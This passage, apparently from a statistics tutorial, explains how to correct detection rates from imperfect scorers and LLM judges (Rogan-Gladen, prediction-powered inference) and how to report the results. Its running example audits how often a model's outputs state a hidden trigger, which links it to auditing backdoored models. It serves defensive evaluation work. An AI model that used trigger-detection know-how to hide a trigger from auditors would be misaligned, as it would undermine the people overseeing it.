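The limit of 20 allows for chance variation. If the true false-positive rate is still 1%, a set of 1,000 controls reaches the limit about 0.3% of the time, so twelve monthly checks have about a 4% chance of a needless alarm. A limit of 15 would raise that chance to well over half. With the limit at 20, the check detects a rise to 2% only about half the time, but a rise to 3% about 98% of the time. Smaller sets detect increases much less reliably. With 300 controls, a limit of 9 gives a similar rate of needless alarms but detects a rise to 3% only a little more than half the time.

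Comparing the two sets helps find the cause. If the scores of the frozen controls have changed, the scorer has changed. If they haven't but the fresh controls fail, the texts have changed, and the auditor should look at the failures by source, length and language. In either case, the auditor sets a new threshold on new tuning controls and measures it on a separate held-out set. The auditor should also rescore every output scored since the last successful check, because a monthly check doesn't show which day the threshold stopped working.

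## Correcting a detection rate for scorer errors

Suppose the hospital auditor asks the model new questions and collects 2,000 outputs without reading them. At the threshold of 0.800, the scorer flags 125 of them, or 6.25% (an invented count). Some of these flags are false alarms, and the scorer misses some statements of the condition, so the prevalence is probably not 6.25%. The auditor has measured both error rates on controls and can use them to estimate the prevalence from the flagged share.

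### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Every flag is either a true detection or a false alarm. With *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and π for the prevalence, the flagged share *r* is therefore

*r* = *s* × π + *f* × (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that judge whether answers are correct, where the "prevalence" is the share of correct answers.

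The estimate for the new outputs is (6.25% − 1%) / (75% − 1%), or 7.1%. That is about 142 outputs, of which the scorer would have flagged 106. The other 19 flags would be false alarms, so about 85% of the flags would be correct.

Subtracting the control rate from the flagged share gives 5.25 points, which is a lower bound on the prevalence, apart from sampling error. The subtraction removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the statements that the scorer missed. The result equals the prevalence multiplied by *s* − *f*, so it's too low unless the scorer is perfect. An auditor who has no positive controls can still use it, because the bound holds whatever the sensitivity is.

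Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected flagged share is too high when the prevalence is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when the prevalence is above it. For the hospital scorer, this crossover is at 3.8%. At a prevalence of 7.1%, the flagged share is slightly too low, but at 0.1% it would be about 1.07%, more than ten times the true prevalence. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% has its crossover at 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of every model that gets fewer than three-quarters of its answers right.

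### The margin of error

All three inputs come from samples. The flagged share is 125 of 2,000 outputs, the false-positive rate is 10 of 1,000 negative controls, and the sensitivity is 150 of 200 positive controls. The *delta method* estimates how uncertain a formula's result is by working out how much a small change in each input would move it. For *n* tested outputs, *m*₀ negative controls and *m*₁ positive controls, it gives

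variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − π)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.88 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 5.4% to 8.8%. The tested outputs account for 69% of the variance, the negative controls for 20% and the positive controls for 11%. An auditor who treated the two error rates as exact would report an interval of 5.7% to 8.5%, which is too narrow.

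Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval. They add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct decision to each set of controls, make a similar adjustment to the tested texts, and shift the centre a little. For the hospital model, this gives almost the same interval, 5.4% to 8.9%. The adjustment matters more when the controls produce no false alarms, because simple intervals fail in that case.

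They tested their interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 30%, 1,000 tested answers and 200 labelled ones. The interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every level of accuracy they tried. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of accuracy.

When the target content is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate. In the example where only 100 of the 100,000 outputs state the condition, the scorer flags 1,074. The formula gives the correct prevalence, 0.1%, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.94%. Scoring more outputs wouldn't help, because 1,000 controls are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough.

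The auditor can narrow the interval by reading the flagged outputs. If they read all 1,074 and find the 75 real statements, they can divide 75 by the sensitivity to get an estimate of 100 statements, without needing the false-positive rate. The interval is then 0.08% to 0.12%. Reading the 125 flagged outputs in the smaller batch would also narrow its interval, to between 5.6% and 8.5% if 106 of the flags were correct.

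### When sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate

A scorer whose sensitivity equals its false-positive rate flags the same share of texts whatever the prevalence, so nobody can recover the prevalence from its flags. If the two rates are merely close, the formula divides by their small difference and magnifies sampling error. An error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.4 points with the hospital scorer, but would move it by 5 points with a scorer that had a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20%. For the same prevalence and numbers of texts, the second scorer's interval would run from 0 to 22%.

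Factors other than the gap between the true and false positive rates (Youden's J) also matter. The next table uses the invented error rates for five thresholds, again with 2,000 outputs, 1,000 negative controls, 200 positive controls and a prevalence of 7.1%.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Gap | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | ±2.9 |
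| 0.75 | 85% | 4% | 0.81 | ±2.2 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 1% | 0.74 | ±1.7 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 0.3% | 0.60 | ±1.8 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0.05% | 0.40 | ±2.2 |

The threshold with the widest gap, 0.70, has the largest margin of error because more than half of its flags are false alarms, and the number of false alarms varies by chance. The auditor's threshold of 0.80 also happens to be the best of the five for estimating prevalence.

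### Correcting the scorer or reading a sample

An auditor who can label 1,200 controls could instead read 1,200 randomly chosen outputs and count the statements. At a prevalence of 7.1%, the count would have a margin of ±1.5 points, compared with ±1.7 for the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate becomes more precise than the count only with more than about 3,500 tested outputs. This comparison understates the work needed for the correction, because finding 200 natural positive controls takes far more than 200 readings. The correction mainly saves work on the next batch, which the auditor can correct with the same controls.

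Lee and colleagues make the same comparison for judges, assuming an unlimited number of judged answers. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, and higher when the true share is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another collection of paired answers, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Whether a scorer reduces the number of human labels needed therefore depends on the task as well as the scorer.

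Labels go further if the auditor divides them well between the two kinds of control. Lee and colleagues' rule, for a scorer with low error rates, is

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*r* − 1) × √(*f* / (1 − *s*))

For the hospital scorer, the rule gives 15 × 0.2 = 3 negative controls for each positive one. The rule doesn't have to be followed exactly, because splitting the 1,200 controls into 900 negative and 300 positive, instead of 1,000 and 200, would hardly change the margin.

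### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative doesn't estimate the two error rates at all. *Prediction-powered inference* takes a random sample of the tested texts, has people label it, and measures how far the scorer's flagged share is from the true share in that sample. It then applies the same correction to the rest:

π = flagged share of the unread texts + (true share − flagged share, both in the sample)

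Suppose the auditor reads 400 of the 2,000 outputs and finds that 28 state the condition. The scorer flagged 21 of those 28 and 4 of the other 372, or 25 in total, so its rate on the 400 outputs is 0.75 percentage points too low. It flagged 100 of the 1,600 unread outputs, or 6.25%. Adding the 0.75 points gives a corrected estimate of 7.0%.

A refinement called *PPI++* adjusts how much weight the scorer gets:

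π = true share in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the unread texts − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate based only on the 400 labels. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance, about 0.66 here. Every method gives the same estimate for the invented counts, so only the margins differ.

| Method, using the same 400 labels | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
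|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 7.0% | ±2.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.0% | ±2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.0% | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | 7.0% | ±1.8 |

Rogan-Gladen does slightly worse than ignoring the scorer, because it has to estimate the sensitivity from only 28 statements.

This ranking holds beyond the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ reaches the smallest variance that any standard estimator can have, and so does fitting the prevalence and both error rates together by maximum likelihood.

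The difference is largest for poor judges. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, Chen and colleagues got Rogan-Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, labelling 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models. The judges there were weak, and their sensitivity and false-positive rate differed by only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true share about as often as they should. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be of much use.

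Prediction-powered inference can also use raw scores such as cosine similarities, so an auditor who only wants the prevalence doesn't need a threshold. Chen and colleagues got their narrowest intervals by using the labelled sample to estimate the average true value at each score, instead of assuming that this average changes linearly with the score.

But all these results assume that the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts in question. Lee and colleagues look at what happens when the labelled set has a different prevalence. The scorer can behave identically on both sets and prediction-powered inference will still be biased, because the number of misses depends on how many statements there are to miss. The bias is

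(1 − *s* + *f*) × (prevalence in the labelled texts − prevalence in the tested texts)

A correction borrowed from one batch can be wrong for another. The auditor read 2,000 outputs earlier to find positive controls, and 200 of them, or 10%, stated the condition. The scorer would have flagged about 168 of the 2,000, or 8.4%, which is 1.6 points too low. Adding 1.6 points to the new batch's 6.25% gives 7.9%, but correcting with the scorer's error rates gives 7.1%. If none of the new outputs stated the condition, the scorer would still flag 1% of them. The borrowed correction would raise this to 2.6%, while Rogan-Gladen would correctly give zero.

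PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the auditor can label a random sample of the batch. Rogan-Gladen suits an auditor whose labels come from elsewhere, such as planted paraphrases and a sibling model, or who wants to use one set of controls to correct many batches with different prevalences. Its intervals are wider, though, and it requires the scorer's error rates to be the same on every batch.

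### One set of error rates for two models

Reusing one model's error rates for another can hide a difference in prevalence. Suppose the auditor tests a second model, and the scorer flags 6.25% of its outputs, the same share as for the first. If the second model talks about hospitals more often, the false-positive rate on its outputs might be 3%, with the sensitivity still at 75%. Its prevalence is then (6.25% − 3%) / (75% − 3%), or 4.5%, compared with 7.1% for the first model. Neither the flagged shares nor estimates corrected with the first model's error rates would show this 2.6-point difference. Even with 1,000 negative and 200 positive controls for each model, the interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 5.3 points, so the auditor would need more data to be confident that the prevalences differ.

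Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out the bias from borrowing another model's error rates. In the notation used here, it is

bias = [π × Δ*s* + (1 − π) × Δ*f*] / (*s* − *f*)

Here π is the prevalence for the model being corrected, *s* and *f* are the borrowed rates, and Δ*s* and Δ*f* are the amounts by which the model's own rates exceed them. For the second hospital model, the bias is 0.955 × 2 points / 0.74, or 2.6 points. The bias is larger for a poor scorer because the denominator, the gap between *s* and *f*, is smaller. Collecting more outputs doesn't reduce the bias.

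Fiedler tested the method on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice exam questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
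|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and its interval was far from the true value. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and the correction treated the extra rejections as real mistakes by Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overshot by 10 points. The judge was too inaccurate for this comparison, since it also accepted around 60% or more of each model's wrong answers.

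Sharing labels across models doesn't let PPI++ avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ would remain unbiased only with λ = 1 / (*s* − *f*), which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Fiedler proposes measuring the gap *s* − *f* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out sharing, as it did in biology, but Fiedler warns that the lack of one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

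The sensitivity and the false-positive rate can both change while the gap stays the same. If the hospital scorer had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 6% on another model, the gap would still be 0.74, but using the old rates would overstate the prevalence by 6.8 points. It's safer to compare the two rates separately. That would have revealed a problem in Fiedler's mathematics data, where the judge's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma (interval 2.1 to 9.9 points). In engineering, the gap again did not clearly differ, but the false-positive rate was 16 points higher for Gemma, and the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

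### Do AI reviewers repeat one another?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen formula in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* to measure how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each reviewed by people and by three language models, and split the reviews into individual criticisms. This produced more than 65,000 pairs of criticisms, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper.

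On 164 pairs with human labels, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 that matched, a sensitivity of 87.1%. It rejected 91 of the 94 that didn't, a specificity of 96.8%. The false-positive rate is therefore 3.2%, and the correction is

π = (*r* − 0.032) / 0.840

| Reviewers | Judged the same | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0 to 7.7% |
| A person and a model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
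| Two different models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the overlap between people but barely changes the overlap between models. The models' measured rate of 20.7% is close to this judge's crossover of 20%, the rate at which its false positives and false negatives cancel out. As a result, two models overlap about six times as often as two people after the correction, up from about three and a half times before it.

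Pairs from the same paper are related, so Kim and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap over papers:

1. Draw 82 papers at random, with replacement, and find the share of their pairs that the judge called the same.
2. Draw a new sensitivity, as if the judge had seen another 70 matching pairs, and a new specificity, as if it had seen another 94 that didn't match.
3. Put all three numbers into the formula.
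4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For pairs of human reviewers, nearly all of the uncertainty calculated with the delta method comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from three errors in 94 non-matching pairs. The exact interval for that rate is 0.7% to 9.0%. The judge called only 6.0% of the human pairs the same, which falls within that interval, so all of those matches could be false positives. Labelling a few hundred more non-matching pairs would reduce the uncertainty far more than adding papers would.

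The 164 labelled pairs also included no pairs of human reviewers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the judge's error rates apply to them. The false-positive rate may be lower for human pairs. Of the 94 labelled pairs that didn't match, 27 (29%) criticised the same part of the paper for different reasons, and these are probably the easiest to mistake for matches. By the judge's count, only about 9% of the non-matching human pairs were like this. If all three false positives were of this kind, the false-positive rate for human pairs would be about 1%, and their overlap would be 5.8%. Two models would then overlap less than four times as often as two people. That is still far more often, so the main finding is safer than the "six times" estimate.

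### Checking that the error rates carry over

The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes that the scorer has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on the tested texts as on the controls. Changes in the scorer or the texts can break this assumption, but the auditor can partly test it on the batch being corrected.

The simplest check is to read the flagged outputs. For the batch of 2,000, the formula predicts that about 106 of the 125 flags are correct. If the auditor finds that only 80 are correct, dividing 80 by the sensitivity gives 107 statements, or 5.3% of outputs. The other 45 flags are false alarms among about 1,893 outputs, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. That is more than double the control rate, so the estimate of 7.1% was too high.

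To check the sensitivity, the auditor also has to read a weighted sample of the batch's unflagged outputs. If the measured sensitivity differs clearly from 75%, the auditor should use the batch's own labels instead of the old controls.

A negative prevalence estimate is another warning. If the scorer flags only 5 of 2,000 outputs, the formula gives a prevalence of −1%. Kim and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, which is sensible for the final figure, but the negative value is useful for checking the controls. At a false-positive rate of 1%, we would expect at least 20 flags even if no output stated the condition. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be chance, so the scorer probably flags the controls by mistake more often than it does the tested outputs.

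Lee and colleagues suggest correcting some mismatches by dividing the texts into groups, such as short and long, correcting each group's detection rate with that group's error rates, and combining the results. Suppose 6 of the auditor's 10 false alarms came from the 250 long controls (2.4%) and 4 from the 750 short ones (0.5%). If half of the new outputs are long, the expected false-positive rate is about 1.5% instead of 1%. With the same sensitivity and a similar prevalence in both groups, the estimate falls from 7.1% to about 6.5%. The auditor must be able to identify the groups without knowing which outputs state the condition, and each group needs enough controls of its own.

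## Reporting results from an imperfect scorer

The hospital auditor's estimate of 7.1% depends on a labelling rule, a threshold, two sets of controls and the assumption that the error rates measured on those controls apply to the new outputs. A reader who sees only the final figure can't check any of this. Medical researchers face the same problem when they report a diagnostic test's accuracy, and they have had a shared checklist for such reports since 2003.

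### A checklist adapted from STARD

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a test's accuracy should report. Most of them also apply to a semantic scorer if we treat the scorer as the test, the texts as patients, and the target content as the disease. The "reference standard", the best available way to establish who has the disease, is then people applying the labelling rule.

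| What to report | STARD items | Details for the hospital model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 3, 27 | Finding leads to test, or estimating how often the model states its trigger |
| Tested texts | 6–9 | Model version, questions, sampling settings, any outputs left out |
| Target definition | 10b, 11 | Labelling rule with borderline examples, number of readers |
| Scorer | 10a | Name and version, full judge prompt, wording of the target, passage length |
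| Threshold | 12a | Value, the rule that produced it, when the auditor fixed it |
| Blinding | 13b | Whether readers could see the scores |
| Unclear or missing results | 15, 16 | Disputed labels, truncated outputs, judge replies with no verdict |
| Other thresholds | 17 | Results at each, and whether the auditor planned them in advance |
| Controls | 18, 21 | How the auditor made them, with the number of each kind |
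| Error rates | 23, 24 | Counts, both rates and their intervals |
| Result | None | Raw and corrected shares, with an interval |

The last row has no STARD item because STARD covers studies that measure a test's accuracy, but the auditor also uses the scorer to estimate how common something is.

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, ask for counts as well as percentages, partly because researchers quite often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity. Item 21 of their checklist is there because accuracy depends on which patients a study includes. In one example, an exercise test detected 39% of patients with one diseased heart vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. The hospital scorer's sensitivity varies with the grade of paraphrase in much the same way, so the auditor should report it by grade.

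A few items need more adjustment. Item 22 covers the time between the test and the reference standard, because a patient's illness can change during it. In an audit the text stays the same, but a company can change a judge it hosts, so the auditor should report the dates when the judge scored the controls and the outputs. Item 25, on harm caused by the test, has no obvious equivalent.

Young recommends publishing a judge's full prompt. Tests by Michail and colleagues showed that changing a word or two can shift both error rates.

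*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items. Those in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* include the sizes of the training and test sets, whether the target condition is as common in the data as it would be in use, and whether the system's outputs are stored for later inspection. Storing outputs is especially useful for a scorer because anyone with the stored scores and labels can try another threshold.

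Researchers often leave checklist items out of their reports. According to *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five mentioned following STARD. An auditor with little space could start with the items that *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* lists as typical of accuracy studies: the test's intended use, the reference standard, the cut-offs, blinding, missing data, and accuracy estimates with intervals.

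### Two versions of the same result

A poor report of the hospital result might consist of one sentence:

> 6.25% of the outputs contained the trigger.

A better version, with invented details, takes a paragraph:

> An output counted as stating the trigger if it gave both the place (a hospital) and the time (night), in any words, as an answer to the question. The auditor collected 2,000 outputs, divided them into overlapping three-sentence passages, and used encoder E, version 2.1, to score each output by its highest passage cosine with "the request comes from a hospital at night". Before collecting these outputs, the auditor had fixed the threshold at 0.800, which flagged 1% of 1,000 outputs from sibling models trained on other conditions. On another 1,000 sibling outputs, the scorer wrongly flagged 10 (1.0%, 95% interval 0.48 to 1.83%). It flagged 150 of 200 statements that readers, without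 seeing the scores, had identified in earlier outputs of the hospital model (75%, 68.4 to 80.8%), but only 20 of the 50 most remote paraphrases. It flagged 125 of the 2,000 new outputs (6.25%). After correction for both error rates, an estimated 7.1% state the trigger (5.4 to 8.8%). This assumes that the error rates are the same on the new outputs, which nobody has read.

The first difference is the definition. "Contained the trigger" could include outputs that mention only hospitals, or that deny the condition.

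The counts matter because 6.25% is also 1 output in 16, which would have a 95% interval from 0.2% to 30%.

The short version also equates the share of outputs the scorer flagged with the share that state the trigger. If the scorer had a false-positive rate of 5% and the same sensitivity, 6.25% flagged would mean a prevalence of 1.8%. With no false positives and a sensitivity of 40%, the prevalence would be 15.6%. A reader needs both error rates to tell these cases apart, and needs to know where the controls came from to judge whether the rates are believable.

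Reporting when the auditor fixed the threshold shows that they didn't pick it after seeing the data, a practice Cohen and colleagues consider especially risky in small studies. Seeing the scores could bias readers' labels in a similar way, so it also helps to report that readers worked without them.

The figure for remote paraphrases is a warning to anyone who wants to apply the scorer to a model that describes its trigger more indirectly. The final sentence states the assumption most likely to be wrong and how to check it.

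If there is room for only one sentence, it could read, "An estimated 7.1% of outputs state the trigger (95% interval 5.4 to 8.8%), based on 125 flags in 2,000 outputs and corrected for false alarms and misses."

### Results at several thresholds

The auditor's main result should use the threshold fixed in advance, but a table of other thresholds shows how much the result depends on that choice. The flag counts below are invented, and the corrections use the error rates from the earlier table of five thresholds.

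| Threshold | Flagged | Raw share | Corrected share | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 322 | 16.1% | 7.4% | ±2.9 |
| 0.75 | 193 | 9.7% | 7.0% | ±2.2 |
| 0.80 | 125 | 6.3% | 7.1% | ±1.7 |
| 0.85 | 93 | 4.7% | 7.3% | ±1.8 |
| 0.90 | 55 | 2.8% | 6.8% | ±2.2 |

The raw share falls by more than 80% from the lowest threshold to the highest, while the corrected share hardly moves. If the corrected share had also fallen steadily, for example from 12% to 4%, the error rates measured on the controls would probably be wrong for this batch. The five estimates use the same outputs and controls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five separate studies.

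Changing the threshold can change the size of a result without changing its direction. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested a system that adds extracts from a knowledge base to a language model's prompt. On 510 questions, ten models named an average of about 92% of the correct items with the extracts and 26.5% without them. But a word-for-word copy of the extracts would have scored 96.4%, and all ten models scored 2.2 to 6.7 points lower.

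These scores came from matching words, so the models might have lost points for paraphrasing. O'Hare rescored the answers and the extracts with an encoder, counting an item as named if some stretch of the text had a high enough cosine similarity with it. The score for copying was 98.0% at a threshold of 0.80, 96.8% at 0.85 and 93.7% at 0.90. In all 30 combinations of model and threshold, the model still scored below the copy, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. The size of the gap was less stable. For Qwen-2.5-72B, it was 5.0 points with word matching and 3.4 with the encoder at 0.80.

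This is good evidence that the shortfall doesn't come from strict word matching. It is weaker than 30 separate confirmations, because the three thresholds apply to the same answers and one encoder produced all the cosines. If that encoder scores matching items higher in the extracts than in ordinary prose, the bias could affect every threshold. O'Hare also had to regenerate the extracts, because the original run saved only how many correct items each one contained. The new extracts match those counts, but if their wording differs from the originals, their cosines could differ too.

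O'Hare interprets the negative sign cautiously. A model gets the same credit for reasoning its way to an item in the extract as for copying it, so the comparison can't show whether the models reasoned.

### Which claims survive which errors

False alarms and misses threaten different claims. With *r* for the flagged share, *f* for the false-positive rate and *s* for the sensitivity, the prevalence π lies between two limits, apart from sampling error:

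*r* − *f* ≤ π ≤ *r* / *s*

Only the lower limit can be calculated without positive controls. The upper limit doesn't depend on the false-positive rate, because false positives can only mean that fewer outputs state the condition. For the hospital model, the limits are 5.25% and 8.3%. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 4.2% of outputs state the condition.

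Misses therefore can't undermine the claim that at least some outputs state the condition. The scorer flagged 125 of 2,000 outputs. If none stated the condition, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 20 flags, and a rate of 1.83%, the top of its interval, would produce about 37. With 35 flags, the claim would be doubtful until somebody read them. If a reader confirms even one flagged output, the claim that at least one output states the condition holds whatever the error rates. But that wouldn't show that the model knows its trigger, because a sibling model can name the condition by luck.

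A claim that no outputs state the condition depends instead on the scorer's sensitivity. Doctors similarly distinguish tests that confirm a disease from tests that rule it out. Cohen and colleagues reprint results from a study that used pain when driving over speed bumps as a sign of appendicitis. Of 34 patients with appendicitis, 33 had the pain, but so did 21 of the 30 without it. Pain is therefore weak evidence of appendicitis, but its absence makes appendicitis unlikely, since only 1 of the 10 patients without pain had appendicitis. The hospital scorer is the opposite kind of test, since a flag is strong evidence that an output states the condition, but the absence of a flag is not strong evidence that it doesn't.

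### When the scorer finds nothing

Suppose the scorer flags none of 100 outputs from another model. If it never raises false alarms, each output has a probability *s* × π of being flagged, so the chance of no flags in *n* outputs is (1 − *s* × π)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

highest plausible prevalence = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *s*

With *n* = 100 and a sensitivity of 75%, the limit is 3.9%, so the result is consistent with a model that states its trigger in one of every 26 outputs.

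| Outputs, none flagged | Limit at 100% sensitivity | At 75% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.75% |

The last column uses the scorer's sensitivity to remote paraphrases, which is the safer choice if the new model's outputs may be indirect. This sensitivity is an estimate, and using the lower end of its interval (68.4%) raises the 3.9% figure to 4.3%.

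Assuming no false alarms is cautious. If the false-positive rate were 1%, the scorer would be less likely to flag nothing, and the limit for 100 outputs would fall to 2.6%. But a scorer with that rate should raise about 10 false alarms in 1,000 outputs, so no flags at all would be suspicious. More often, in a null result, the scorer flags several outputs and a reader finds that none states the condition. The formula still works because it requires only that there be no confirmed statements.

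The auditor might write: "The scorer flagged none of 100 outputs. At a sensitivity of 75%, up to 3.9% of outputs could still state the trigger." Without positive controls, the auditor can report only that the scorer flagged nothing, and can't give an upper limit on the prevalence.

O'Hare used GPT-4.1 to check 60 cases in which a correct item was missing from the extract and word matching had found no sign of it in the answer. GPT-4.1 found no overlooked correct answers, and O'Hare reports this null result with an upper limit of about 6%. That limit assumes GPT-4.1's verdicts were correct. If GPT-4.1 recognised only 75% of such answers, the limit would be 8%. It would probably be higher still because the cases were drawn from only 76 different items, repeated across ten models.

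Unclear results can also change a null finding, so they need reporting too. O'Hare required the judge to quote the words that supported each verdict. In 18 of the 423 cases checked, the judge couldn't do so even when asked again. O'Hare calculated the results three times: with those verdicts accepted, with the items counted as absent, and with the cases left out. Of the items in the extract that word matching hadn't found in the answer, the answer really omitted 71% to 83%, depending on the calculation. Of the items that word matching had found, the judge confirmed 97.1% in all three calculations.

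### A range or a corrected estimate

Correcting a detection rate requires the scorer's error rates, which have to be estimated from labels. Young, who had no human labels, recommends reporting the range across scorers instead (69.7% to 82.6% for the hints). A range is also more informative than a corrected estimate when the labels come from texts unlike those tested, or when researchers haven't decided which definition they care about. Sampling error is too small to explain Young's range, since the 95% interval at each end is less than 2 points wide.

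The objection is that such a range mixes different definitions. Young attributes the spread to the difference between mention and dependence. If that is right, the range doesn't express uncertainty about a single quantity, and 76% isn't a reasonable compromise between the two ends, because they measure different things. The range also depends on which scorers the researcher happened to try, and adding a very lenient one widens it without revealing anything new about the texts. If all the scorers miss the same kind of text, the true share under either definition could lie outside the range.

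The objection holds for ranges across definitions, but not for the use of several scorers. O'Hare avoids the problem by reporting two figures as different quantities, without calling the gap between them a margin of error. Of the correct items that appeared in the extracts, 93.1% reappeared in the answers. An estimated 90.5% appeared there in the relationship the question asked about, according to the judge (95% interval 88.4 to 92.3%).

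The hospital auditor can do the same by reporting that an estimated 7.1% of outputs give both the place and the time, and that 11% (an invented figure) give at least one of them. The auditor can then report a range for each definition. If a second scorer, corrected with its own controls, gives an estimate of 6.4% for outputs with both details, the range from 6.4% to 7.1% describes a single quantity. If the second scorer gives 12%, at least one of the two sets of error rates is probably wrong for these outputs, and the auditor should read a sample before publishing either estimate.
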